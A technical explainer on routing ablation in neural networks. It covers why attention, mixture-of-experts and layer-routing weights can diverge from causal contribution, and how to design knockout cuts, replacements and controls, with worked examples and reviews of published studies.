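# Testing which information sources a neural network uses by ablating its routing weights

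## Routing weights, information sources and the question ablation answers

Routing ablation tests which information sources a neural network uses. It is a method from interpretability, the study of how trained AI models work internally, and ablation means removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. Many networks combine several vectors by multiplying each by a number, called a routing weight, and adding the results. Anyone with access to the network can record these weights as it runs. A large weight suggests that the network relies on the vector it multiplies. To check, an experimenter removes the weight while the network processes an input, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes.

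### The mixing step

The operation at issue is a weighted sum:

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, or o = Σ aᵢvᵢ for short.

Each vᵢ is a source, a vector (a list of numbers) that the network can use at that point. Each aᵢ is a routing weight, a single number. The network normally computes its routing weights anew for each input, whereas its parameters, which people also call weights, stay fixed after training.

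The routing weights usually come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores sᵢ into positive numbers that sum to one: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). All the weights share one denominator, so raising one score lowers every other weight. A source can therefore get a large weight because its own score is high or because the other scores are low.

The best-known mixing step is attention in the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call attention "really just a weighted sum of context vectors", with complications in how the weights are computed and what is summed. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The score between a reading token and a source token is the dot product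 of the reading token's query and the source token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network sums the values multiplied by these weights. In a model that works from left to right, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. One set of query, key and value computations is called an attention head, and several heads run in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer.

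Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence opening "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", the reader cannot know whether the pronoun means the chicken or the road, and their illustration shows high attention weights on both words. In a simplified version with invented numbers, "it" draws on three sources, "chicken", "road" and "cross", with scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), the head's weighted sum is (0.8, 0.9).

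A transformer stacks many layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, then the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) sublayer processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each token's position, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which represents the token itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself.

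That running total is a mixing step with every weight fixed at one. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed weights with a softmax over the outputs of earlier layers, so that each layer can take more from some predecessors than from others. The sources are the embedding and the earlier outputs at the same token position. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), the receiving layer scores each earlier output by rescaling it to a standard size and taking its dot product with the layer's own learned query vector. The weighted sum uses the outputs at their original size, so a vector's length affects the result but not its weight. The query is the same for every token, but the weights can still vary by token because the earlier outputs do, as Sebastian Raschka points out in an explainer also titled *Attention Residuals*. Storing every earlier output takes memory,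 so a variant called Block Attention Residuals reduces this by summing the outputs within each block of layers and applying the softmax to the block totals.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models contain a third kind of mixing step. In place of one MLP sublayer, they have many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) writes the layer's output as the sum of gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts, where x is the token's vector. The output of expert i, Eᵢ(x), is the source, and its gate value, gᵢ(x), is the routing weight. In OLMoE, one of the three models the paper examines, the router picks 8 of 64 experts. In the paper's formula, the softmax runs over all the experts but the sum covers only the chosen ones, so the weights in use add up to less than one, which matters when rescaling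 them.

A single network can combine attention modules, MoE modules and Block Attention Residuals, as the language model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) does. Each of its residual blocks spans four attention modules and four MoE modules.

### Weight, contribution and content

People who look at routing weights often treat three questions as one: how much weight a source gets, how much the output would change without it, and what information it supplied.

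The answer to the first question is the source's routing mass, which is the weight that a source or group of sources receives, usually averaged over inputs, positions, heads or layers. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) averages at the final answer token and only over examples that the network got right. Averaging differently could rank the sources differently for the same network.

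The second question concerns causal contribution, which is the change in the network's output when a source's weight is removed and everything downstream is recomputed. For an expert at a given token, Engmann and colleagues measure this as the loss without the expert minus the loss with it. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. They separately record how far the ablation shifts the residual stream, because that shift may not affect the prediction.

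The invented example shows that mass and contribution can differ greatly. Suppose that everything downstream depends only on the second number of the head's sum, 0.9. Dropping "chicken", which has 70% of the weight, leaves that number at 0.9, while dropping "road", which has 20%, lowers it to 0.1. But if the experimenter drops "chicken" and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, the weight on "road" rises from 0.2 to two thirds, and the second number rises from 0.9 to 3. The rescaling alone makes "chicken" appear to matter a great deal, even though it contributes nothing to that number.

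Neither figure answers the third question. The 4 in the value for "road" might encode that the word is a noun, that it is singular or that it names a place, and removing it would have the same effect in each case. Elhage and colleagues note that which tokens an attention head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. The attention weights determine the first, and the matrices that produce and transform the values determine the second. Javadov also notes that cutting a routing weight tests reliance on a pathway but does not delete the information, which may reach the output by another route.

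### Observing and intervening

The gap between mass and contribution is an instance of a distinction that the computer scientist Judea Pearl built into a hierarchy of causal questions. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, illustrates the first level, association, with a shop: seeing a customer buy toothpaste makes it more likely that the customer also buys floss, and sales records are enough to establish that. The second level is intervention. What happens if the shop doubles the price? Past sales cannot answer, because customers may behave differently under the new price. In symbols, the first level deals in P(y | x), the probability of y given that one sees x, and the second in P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that one sets x. (A third level covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.)

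A chart of average routing weights belongs to the first level because it shows what the network did without intervention. Whether the output would change without a given source is a second-level question.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that data from a lower level of the hierarchy almost always leave higher-level answers undetermined. The exception is when someone has the underlying mechanisms and can work out the causal answer by simulating them. A neural network with accessible parameters seems to fit this exception, because the experimenter can run the same input twice and change only one routing weight. The experimenter can therefore learn what a source contributes despite the theorem, but inferring the contribution from the recorded weights without the second run is unreliable.

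In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the hierarchy to research on language models. One example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the activity is the only mechanism for refusal, since other pathways could also produce it, or that the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings,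 and the estimate depends on how they mapped verbs such as "encodes" onto Pearl's levels.

They advise stating the estimand, which is the exact quantity an experiment targets, and the class of interventions it is based on. For a routing ablation, the estimand might be "the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, over these 200 prompts, when the last token cannot attend to any name in layers 10 to 20 and the remaining weights are rescaled". Changing the prompts, the layers or the rescaling defines a different quantity, which may have a different value.

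### Who relies on the answer

Researchers who explain individual predictions were the first large group to rely on routing weights. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace how these researchers moved from mapping attention to removing heads, after experiments led to a dispute over how much the maps explained.

Engineers use attention weights to decide which tokens to discard. Models that handle images turn each picture into hundreds of tokens (576 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), and many pruning methods keep the ones that receive the most attention. In *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, Song, Ham and colleagues (2026) changed the padding colour of images, added mild noise or rescaled them, and found that the attention rankings shifted markedly even though the images' meaning stayed the same. Among tokens with similar average attention, removing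 those whose attention fluctuated most reduced accuracy less than removing the steady ones.

They also compared selection by attention with selection by diversity, which aims for a varied set of tokens relevant to the question. With 64 tokens kept, attention scored 52.1 and diversity 51.7 on a test of reading text in images. On GQA, a test of questions about scenes, they scored 55.6 and 58.7. Across four benchmarks, only 18% to 26% of the tokens kept by either method were kept by both. Attention is evidently somewhat useful as a guide, but if two largely different sets of tokens work about equally well, we cannot conclude from a high weight that a particular token is needed. *RI-Prune* (2026) reports a weaker result for questions that span several images, where two established pruning methods, FastV and VisionZip, were only marginally better than random choice at keeping the tokens that support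 the correct answer.

Expert pruning relies on the same kind of inference when it uses routing statistics to choose which experts to delete. A different use is in oversight, where a person monitoring a model that writes out its reasoning before answering needs to know whether the answer depends on that text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, argue that transcripts alone are not enough to determine this, and one of their tests blocks attention from the answer to the reasoning.

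### The steps of a routing ablation

The order below matters mainly because the early choices fix what the later numbers can mean.

1. Name the sources. List the vectors that enter the mixing step and sort them into source families, groups that the experimenter will remove together. Javadov, working on Block Attention Residuals, used four: the embedding, the current block, the most recently completed block and all older blocks. Families that overlap make it hard to say which one an effect belongs to.

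2. Choose the cut. Decide at which layers, sublayers, heads and token positions the weights will go. A narrow cut helps to locate an effect, while a broad one is more likely to catch sources that can stand in for one another.

3. Choose the replacement. The experimenter can leave a gap, put in an average vector, or mask and renormalise, which means setting the chosen weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one. In attention, setting a score to minus infinity before the softmax does both parts of the last option at once.

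4. Choose the measures and controls. Common measures are the log-probability drop (how much the logarithm of the correct answer's probability falls), the share of answers that change, and the KL divergence, which measures how far one output distribution lies from another and is zero when they are equal. A control shows what the same procedure yields where the answer is known or where the routing means nothing. Javadov ran identical cuts on a second network whose routing weights followed a fixed formula whatever the input.

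5. Run the network on the same inputs with and without the cut, recomputing everything downstream. Recording the routing mass on the uncut runs allows a direct comparison of weight and effect.

6. Interpret the result as the effect of that cut, with that replacement, on those inputs. If the output changes by more than the controls do, it relied on the pathway under those conditions. If it does not change, the source may be idle, or another pathway may have made up for the loss.

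## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

A routing weight sets how much of a source enters the mixture. The effect of removing the source also depends on what it contains, what the other sources contain, and what later layers do with the mixture. A short derivation separates these factors.

### What removal does to the mixture

Let F be the source family that the experimenter removes, and let A be the total weight of its members at one mixing step. Let f be the family's average content, weighted by those same weights, and let r be the weighted average of the sources that remain. If all the weights sum to one, the mixture is

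o = A f + (1 − A) r.

If the experimenter sets F's weights to zero and leaves the others alone, only the second term survives. If the experimenter also rescales the other weights to sum to one, the mixture becomes r. The shifts are therefore

- zeroing without rescaling: −A f
- masking and renormalising: A(r − f).

They differ by A r, the extra helping of the remaining sources that rescaling puts in F's place. (Where the weights sum to less than one, as in some MoE layers, the second formula still holds if the experimenter rescales to the old total.)

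The same expression appears in work on KV cache eviction. A language model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, and eviction methods delete some of them to save memory. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, prove that deleting a group of tokens shifts the attention output by the sum of aᵢ(o − vᵢ) over the deleted tokens, divided by 1 − A. Substituting for o gives A(r − f). *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a single token matters only if it receives non-negligible attention and its value differs meaningfully from the current output.

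The shift in the mixture matters only if it changes the network's output. Let y be the measured output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and let ∇y be its gradient, which lists how fast y changes with each coordinate of the mixture. For a small shift, y changes by roughly the dot product of ∇y and the shift, which is −A ∇y·f for zeroing and A ∇y·(r − f) for renormalising.

### A worked example

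Take three sources with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and contents (1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (0, 5). The mixture is (0.93, 0.5). Suppose the output is the second coordinate, 0.5, so the first-order estimate is exact.

| Removed | Weight | Change when zeroed | Change when renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 0.6 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Second source | 0.3 | 0 | +0.21 |
| Third source | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
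| First and second together | 0.9 | 0 | +4.5 |

The whole output comes from the third source. Removing it lowers the output by 0.5 under either rule, because the other two sources have a zero in that coordinate, which rescaling doesn't change.

The first source also has a zero there, so zeroing its weight changes nothing by itself. Renormalising then raises the third source's weight from 0.1 to 0.25 and the output from 0.5 to 1.25. In the formula, f is 0 and r is 1.25 in this coordinate, so the shift is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. As with "chicken" in the earlier example, the change comes entirely from amplifying another source. An experimenter who ranked sources only by the size of the change would put the first above the third. The direction of the change is a clue here, since losing a useful source would not normally raise the output, but it isn't a reliable clue. If the third source held −5, removing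 the first would lower the output by 0.75.

The last row shows that effects do not add up across sources. Removing only the first source changes the output by 0.75, and removing only the second changes it by 0.21, but removing both changes it by 4.5 because the third source then takes all the weight. Because of such interactions, finding the group of tokens whose removal disturbs attention least is computationally intractable in general, so Zhang and colleagues score tokens one at a time. They could try every combination on small sets of low-attention tokens, and there the group chosen by these scores disturbed the output at most 1.16 times as much as the best possible group in the median case. One-at-a-time scores therefore seem fairly reliable for tokens with little weight, but much less so for a family that holds most of the weight.

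### Where weight and effect part

In the simplest case, the source's vector f is close to zero, so its contribution A f is too, even if its weight A is large. Removing the source and renormalising still shifts the mixture by about A r, because the other sources' weights increase to make up the total. This matters for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention but usually contribute little.

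A source may also be nearly equal to the rest, which makes r − f small. Suppose the output in the example were the first coordinate, 0.93. Zeroing the first source would lower it by 0.6. Renormalising would lower it by only about 0.1, because the second source holds nearly the same value and takes over much of the weight. The first source therefore supplied 0.6 of the output, and the other sources could replace all but about 0.1 of that.

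A heavily weighted source can also contribute little because later layers ignore its content. The first source in the original example is long and heavily weighted, but nothing reads the coordinate it fills. In a real network, you can't tell this from the weights alone. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models instructed not to use a particular word. Among the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These averages did not separate success from failure, but they were taken over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

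Finally, non-linear layers can make the first-order estimate wrong. Suppose the next layer outputs x − 1 when the second coordinate, x, exceeds 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. At x = 0.5 the output and the gradient are both 0, so the estimated effect of removing any source is 0. This is correct for the third source, the only one that contributes to x, because removing it leaves the output at 0. But removing the first source, which contributes nothing to x, and renormalising the remaining weights raises x to 1.25 and the output to 0.25. Ablation would therefore suggest that the network uses the first source and not the third.

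Normalisation, a non-linear step, can erase the difference between the two removal rules. *Depth Memory* explains that each layer in Attention Residuals rescales its mixture to a standard size before processing it. Zeroing leaves (1 − A) r and renormalising leaves r. These point in the same direction, so the layer receives practically the same input under either rule. In ordinary attention, the head's sum enters the residual stream at its actual length, so the choice of rule makes a difference.

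### The dispute over attention

In 2019, researchers argued about the link between weight and effect, mostly using networks simpler than today's. A typical network had a recurrent encoder, which reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each position, followed by one attention layer and a classifier. The encoders read in both directions, so the vector at any word could carry information about all the other words.

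Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such networks on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

The first test compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. The comparison used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and class. When the recurrent encoder was replaced with one that processed each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between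 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose in the encoder. Deleting a word also changes the vectors at other positions, whereas an attention weight applies only to the vector at one position, which may itself contain information from other words.

For the second test, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and often found little change in the output, even when one word had held a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 in classification. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but weights that emphasized "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Such alternatives were common, except for patients whom the network classified as diabetic from their hospital notes. In those notes, a few words were strong evidence, and moving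 attention away from them changed the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, came closer to a modern routing ablation. On four datasets with five or ten classes, they set chosen attention weights to zero, renormalised the rest and reran only the classifier, which kept the encoder out of the comparison. They renormalised because the sum would otherwise shrink towards zero, giving the classifier inputs unlike those in its training.

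In the recurrent models for which Serrano and Smith give detailed figures, 8% to 12% of cases were ones where removing the most heavily weighted item changed the decision but removing a random item did not. The reverse was rare. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically spread attention over ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence was spread across the text, so that any one of several sentences could be enough to determine the text's class.

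They then removed items one after another until the decision changed, and compared different orders of removal. Removing the items with the highest weights first usually took fewer removals than a random order. Ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight took fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did. The derivation above helps to explain this, because the gradient with respect to a weight aᵢ is ∇y·vᵢ, which depends on both the source's content and how the classifier uses it. Multiplying this gradient by aᵢ gives the first-order estimate of the drop in y from zeroing that source, and ranking by this product often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone. In models without an encoder, ranking by weight did about as well as ranking by gradient,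 or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights. Alternative weights were also too easy to find. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces their weighted sum to a single number, which many sets of weights can produce.

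Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training networks with uniform weights instead of learned ones. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because weights that a network does not need cannot explain much. On a diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

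They gave the attention weights from a trained recurrent network to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights. So the recurrent network's weights held information about which words matter that was useful outside that network. They also trained networks to imitate the original's predictions using different attention weights. This worked, though the alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. With these alternative weights, the simple model scored only 0.700 on film reviews, but on one of the four datasets, about anaemia, it did as well as with the original weights.

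The two sides' results are compatible. Weights can be a useful guide to which words tend to matter across a dataset, even if changing the weights would leave many individual predictions the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. Their uniform-weight baseline is probably the most useful part of this work for someone planning an ablation, because it shows whether the network gains anything from its learned routing.

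### Correcting for the length of the source

A partial remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it scales. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) did this for BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They measured each source vector's length after the head's value and output matrices had transformed it, so they were measuring the vector the head adds.

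Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to [SEP], a marker that separates passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors multiplied by those weights were short. Across heads and texts, the weight on [SEP] and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights did not follow word frequency in this way.

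The correction also helped with word alignment, a task that has known answers. Each English word in a German-to-English translation model was matched to the German word with the highest score, and the matches were compared with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 using weights alone and 25.0 using weighted lengths.

The gain may be smaller for current language models. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, kept only the highest-ranked tokens at every head and layer of nine models and measured how many each model needed to stay close to its normal loss. Ranking by weight did far better than choosing at random. Ranking by weight times the length of the value vector gave similar results in most of the models, with the clearest improvement in Llama-2-7B. Weight is evidently a decent guide to which tokens to keep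 in bulk. Rescaling the surviving weights could also substantially reduce the number of tokens needed. Mudarisov and colleagues measured length before applying the output matrix, so their score differs slightly from the one Kobayashi and colleagues used.

For a single source, the weighted length is the size of the shift that zeroing its weight causes. It does not measure the direction of the shift, how later layers use it, or what the remaining sources would supply instead. In the worked example, the weighted lengths are 0.6, 0.33 and 0.5, so the first source still ranks highest.

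Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, account for direction by scoring each weighted vector by how close it lies to the full sum, so a long vector that points against the sum scores low. In the example, the three sources would get 42%, 23% and 35% of the importance. The first still ranks highest because the score measures closeness to the whole mixture, not to the coordinate that matters. Using one ordinary run per input, they trace the important connections in a small language model in 5 seconds for 50 examples. They cite 8 minutes for a search based on patching, which copies internal vectors from a run on one input into a run on another. Such a score can suggest which sources to ablate, but it does not replace the ablation.

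### Sources that overlap

Correcting for length does not help when the sources are nearly identical. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that this problem affected the recurrent networks in the 2019 dispute. They measured conicity, the average cosine similarity between each position's vector and the mean vector, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions. When the vectors are this similar, shuffling the weights barely changes the mixture.

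To test the explanation, they trained networks with a penalty on conicity. The penalty cut conicity by 71% to 93%, while accuracy stayed within 8% (relative) of the original. In these networks, shuffling the weights changed the outputs considerably, and removing items from the highest weight down changed decisions after far fewer removals. The penalty may also have changed the networks in other ways, but this is stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and insensitivity would be.

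Information sources can overlap in a transformer even without recurrence, because each attention layer copies information between positions. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then compared its attention weights with the effect of blanking out each input word. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.10 in the next three, where the weights were also fairly uniform. By then, each position's vector held much more than the word originally there. Tracing the weights back through all the layers raised the correlation to about 0.7 at the top of this model. On a larger pretrained model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the traced weights with gradients instead, and the correlation stayed below 0.15.

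The same problem can arise when a network routes between layers. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) examines routing where the sources are cumulative states, each the running total of everything up to a given layer. Neighbouring totals share most of their content, so they get similar scores and the softmax spreads its weight among them. In a 28-layer model, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers. It stayed around 0.6 when the sources were only the differences between successive states. Averaged over depth, the largest weight was 0.35 with cumulative states and 0.62 with differences.

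Weights on cumulative states are hard to interpret because each state includes the outputs of earlier layers. Suppose three layers produce v₁, v₂ and v₃, and the sources are v₁, v₁ + v₂ and v₁ + v₂ + v₃, each with a weight of one third. The first layer's output is in all three sources, so its total coefficient in the mixture is 1. If the experimenter removes the first source and renormalises the weights, that coefficient is still 1. The ablation suggests that the first layer does not matter, even though its output was never removed from the mixture.

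The comparison between 0.2 and 0.6 needs some care, however. The original Attention Residuals design routes over separate layer outputs, not cumulative states, as *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) also describes. Luo and colleagues had no public code, so they built their own version for the comparison. Their listing of it resets the running total at block boundaries, which would limit the overlap. A largest weight of 0.2 is also still selective, although they call the flatter weights near-uniform, because equal shares among 28 sources would be about 0.04 each.

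In the baseline, the weighted sum replaces the layer's input. The new method instead adds it to a residual stream that already contains every earlier difference at a weight of one. A difference with a routing weight of 0.6 therefore enters with a total coefficient of 1.6, and removing the routing weight still leaves 1. The sharper weights may make it easier to see which earlier differences a layer favours, but setting one of them to zero removes less than half of that difference's direct contribution to the layer's input.

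## Designing the cut: which connections to remove and what takes their place

A cut's scope (which connections lose their weight) and its replacement rule (what the network receives instead) can each change the measured effect several-fold, so two studies of the same model may have different results even if neither contains a mistake.

### Sorting the sources into families

Each source that the mixing step can use should belong to exactly one family. Experimenters most easily forget the reading token itself, which can attend to its own vector, and tokens with no obvious meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text, line breaks and the fixed wording of a prompt template.

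Families of connections can overlap by accident. Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a language model should complete with "Apple". An experimenter might compare the effects of blocking the subject, the relation, the first token and the last token, but the first token is part of the subject and the last is part of the relation. If blocking the subject and blocking the first token both make "Apple" less likely, the network may depend on the company's name, or it may only depend on having something in first position. To avoid this ambiguity, the experimenter can give every token a single label, or use prompts in which the labels fall on different tokens.

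A family of connections can also be too broad. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 93.5% of 200 attempts at LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated tasks. Stopping the tokens that produce its actions from attending to any text lowered success to 39.0%. Blocking only the words of the instruction left success at 86.0%, while blocking only the start marker and the closing line break lowered it to 57.5%. The drop to 39.0% therefore doesn't by itself show that the model uses the words of the instruction as it acts. The start marker and line break have no content of their own, though they may have picked up information about the task in earlier layers.

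The two separate losses add up to 43.5 percentage points, but blocking all the text caused a loss of 54.5. Each group could therefore partly compensate when the other was blocked, which is a reason to test a combined family as well as its parts.

### Reading positions, heads and sublayers

The usual way to cut attention is attention knockout, introduced by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They wanted to find out when information about a subject reaches the position where a model predicts the next word. To block one position from reading another, they added minus infinity to the attention score between them before the softmax, in every head of a layer. The softmax then sets that attention weight to zero and rescales the others to sum to one in a single step.

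"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. The experiments blocked the last position from attending to the subject tokens, to the other tokens or to itself, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered this probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

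In these experiments, only the last position lost access to the subject, whose information could still reach it through another token. The cut therefore tests direct transfer, as Geva and colleagues intended. Testing whether the network depends on the subject at all would require blocking every later position from reading it.

Early layers can process the subject even when blocking it there has little effect. Geva and colleagues found that these layers were adding related facts to the vector at the subject's last token, a step that does not involve the final position of the prompt. They detected this with a different cut, setting the updates from either the attention or the MLP sublayers to zero at that token for ten consecutive layers. They then checked how many words related to the subject they could still read from its vector, and found that the early MLP sublayers contributed most.

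Geva and colleagues cut all heads together, so they could not tell which heads carried the information. Cutting one head tests a more specific hypothesis, but the other heads at that layer can still carry information from the same source.

### Why one layer is often too few

Blocking a connection at a single layer often has little effect because the source's vector stays in the residual stream. A token that cannot read it at layer 20 can read nearly the same vector at layer 21.

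Geva and colleagues therefore blocked several neighbouring layers at once and moved this window through the network. The window covered 9 layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, just under a fifth of the depth in both. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) had the same problem with patching in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. When they restored the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time in Pythia-2.8b, the transformer they used for comparison, a pattern was barely visible, so they restored ten layers together.

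Shi and colleagues used cuts of several sizes. Cutting a pathway in all layers tests whether the model needs it at all. Cutting it in single layers, or in windows of 3, 5 or 7 layers, helps locate where the model depends on it. If the all-layer cut does severe damage but every smaller cut does little, they conclude that the pathway is probably spread over many layers. If cutting a narrow window causes a large drop, they treat those layers as a candidate bottleneck.

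Both patterns appear in π0.5 on LIBERO-10. When the action tokens could not attend to the images at any layer, success fell to zero. In the layer-by-layer sweep, it fell to 4% at the most vulnerable layer, which points to a bottleneck. Blocking the text at all layers lowered success to 39.0%, but in the sweep success stayed close to normal at every layer.

OpenVLA, the other main model in the study, behaved differently. Blocking its text reduced success to zero in the all-layer cut and in local cuts at several places in the sweep. Shi and colleagues describe its information as more broadly distributed, but the layers are not interchangeable. Since several local cuts were each enough to cause failure, the model probably needs to read the text at several stages, and no other layer makes up for a missed one.

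Wider windows make it harder to tell which layers are responsible for an effect. A drop under a 9-layer window centred on layer 20 could come from any layer between 16 and 24, or from several together. Windows at either end of the network may also contain fewer layers, which makes effects there look smaller. It helps to report more than one window size, and to give each as a share of the network's depth when comparing models.

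### When one connection cannot be cut cleanly

In a transformer, a single number controls each connection, so the experimenter can remove one connection precisely. This is harder in Mamba, a language model without attention. It carries information from earlier tokens in a running state, which each layer updates token by token. Before a token's vector enters that state, a short convolution blends it with the vectors of the three preceding tokens, and a non-linear function transforms the result.

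The state update itself is linear once the model has computed its coefficients for a given input. This makes it possible to write the output at token i as a weighted sum over earlier tokens. The weight on token j is

M_ij = Q_i · H_ij · K_j,

where K_j governs how token j enters the state, H_ij how much of it survives until token i, and Q_i how token i reads the state. Researchers call these weights Mamba's hidden attention.

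Sharma and colleagues tried to cut a connection by subtracting the earlier token's contribution from the later token's output. But the model could often still use the earlier token when copying text or recalling facts, because the convolution had already mixed it into the next three tokens. The non-linear function made it hard to calculate how much of the earlier token those three contained.

Sharma and colleagues settled for a coarser cut. At the chosen token, they replaced the vector that enters the convolution with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in windows of ten layers. On 700 facts, replacing it at the non-subject tokens in early-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Replacing it at the subject had an effect in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. But this cut blocks information from the token to every later position, so,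 as they acknowledge, it cannot isolate what passes directly to the last position, which Geva and colleagues had been able to do in transformers.

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual InformationFlow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) returned to single connections, setting M_ij to zero for chosen pairs of tokens in 9-layer windows. On 672 facts that all the tested models got right, blocking the last token's access to the subject in the later-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in two generations of Mamba as well as in GPT-2. The hidden weights evidently carry information that the answer depends on. Information still leaks through the convolution, however, so a small effect in Mamba is weaker evidence that the model does not use a source than in a transformer.

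The results from Endy and colleagues show why window sizes need care. A nine-layer window covered 37.5% of the network in the smallest Mamba model, and the cuts impaired the smallest models much more than the larger ones. Endy and colleagues plot each result at the first layer of its window, whereas Geva and colleagues plot it at the centre layer, so the same nine-layer window would appear four layers apart in the two sets of charts.

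When Endy and colleagues removed the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, almost regardless of its starting value. The cause is unclear. Mamba has no softmax to redistribute the removed weight among the remaining connections, so nothing replaces what was cut. The increase may reflect how the model reacts to that loss more than how it normally works.

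### Screening with gradients

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 512 million attention connections on a 1,000-token prompt, and testing each would take its own run. For patching experiments, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, propose first estimating each component's effect by multiplying the planned change to that component by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Estimating the effects of all components on a pair of prompts takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. They then run the real intervention on the components with the largest estimates.

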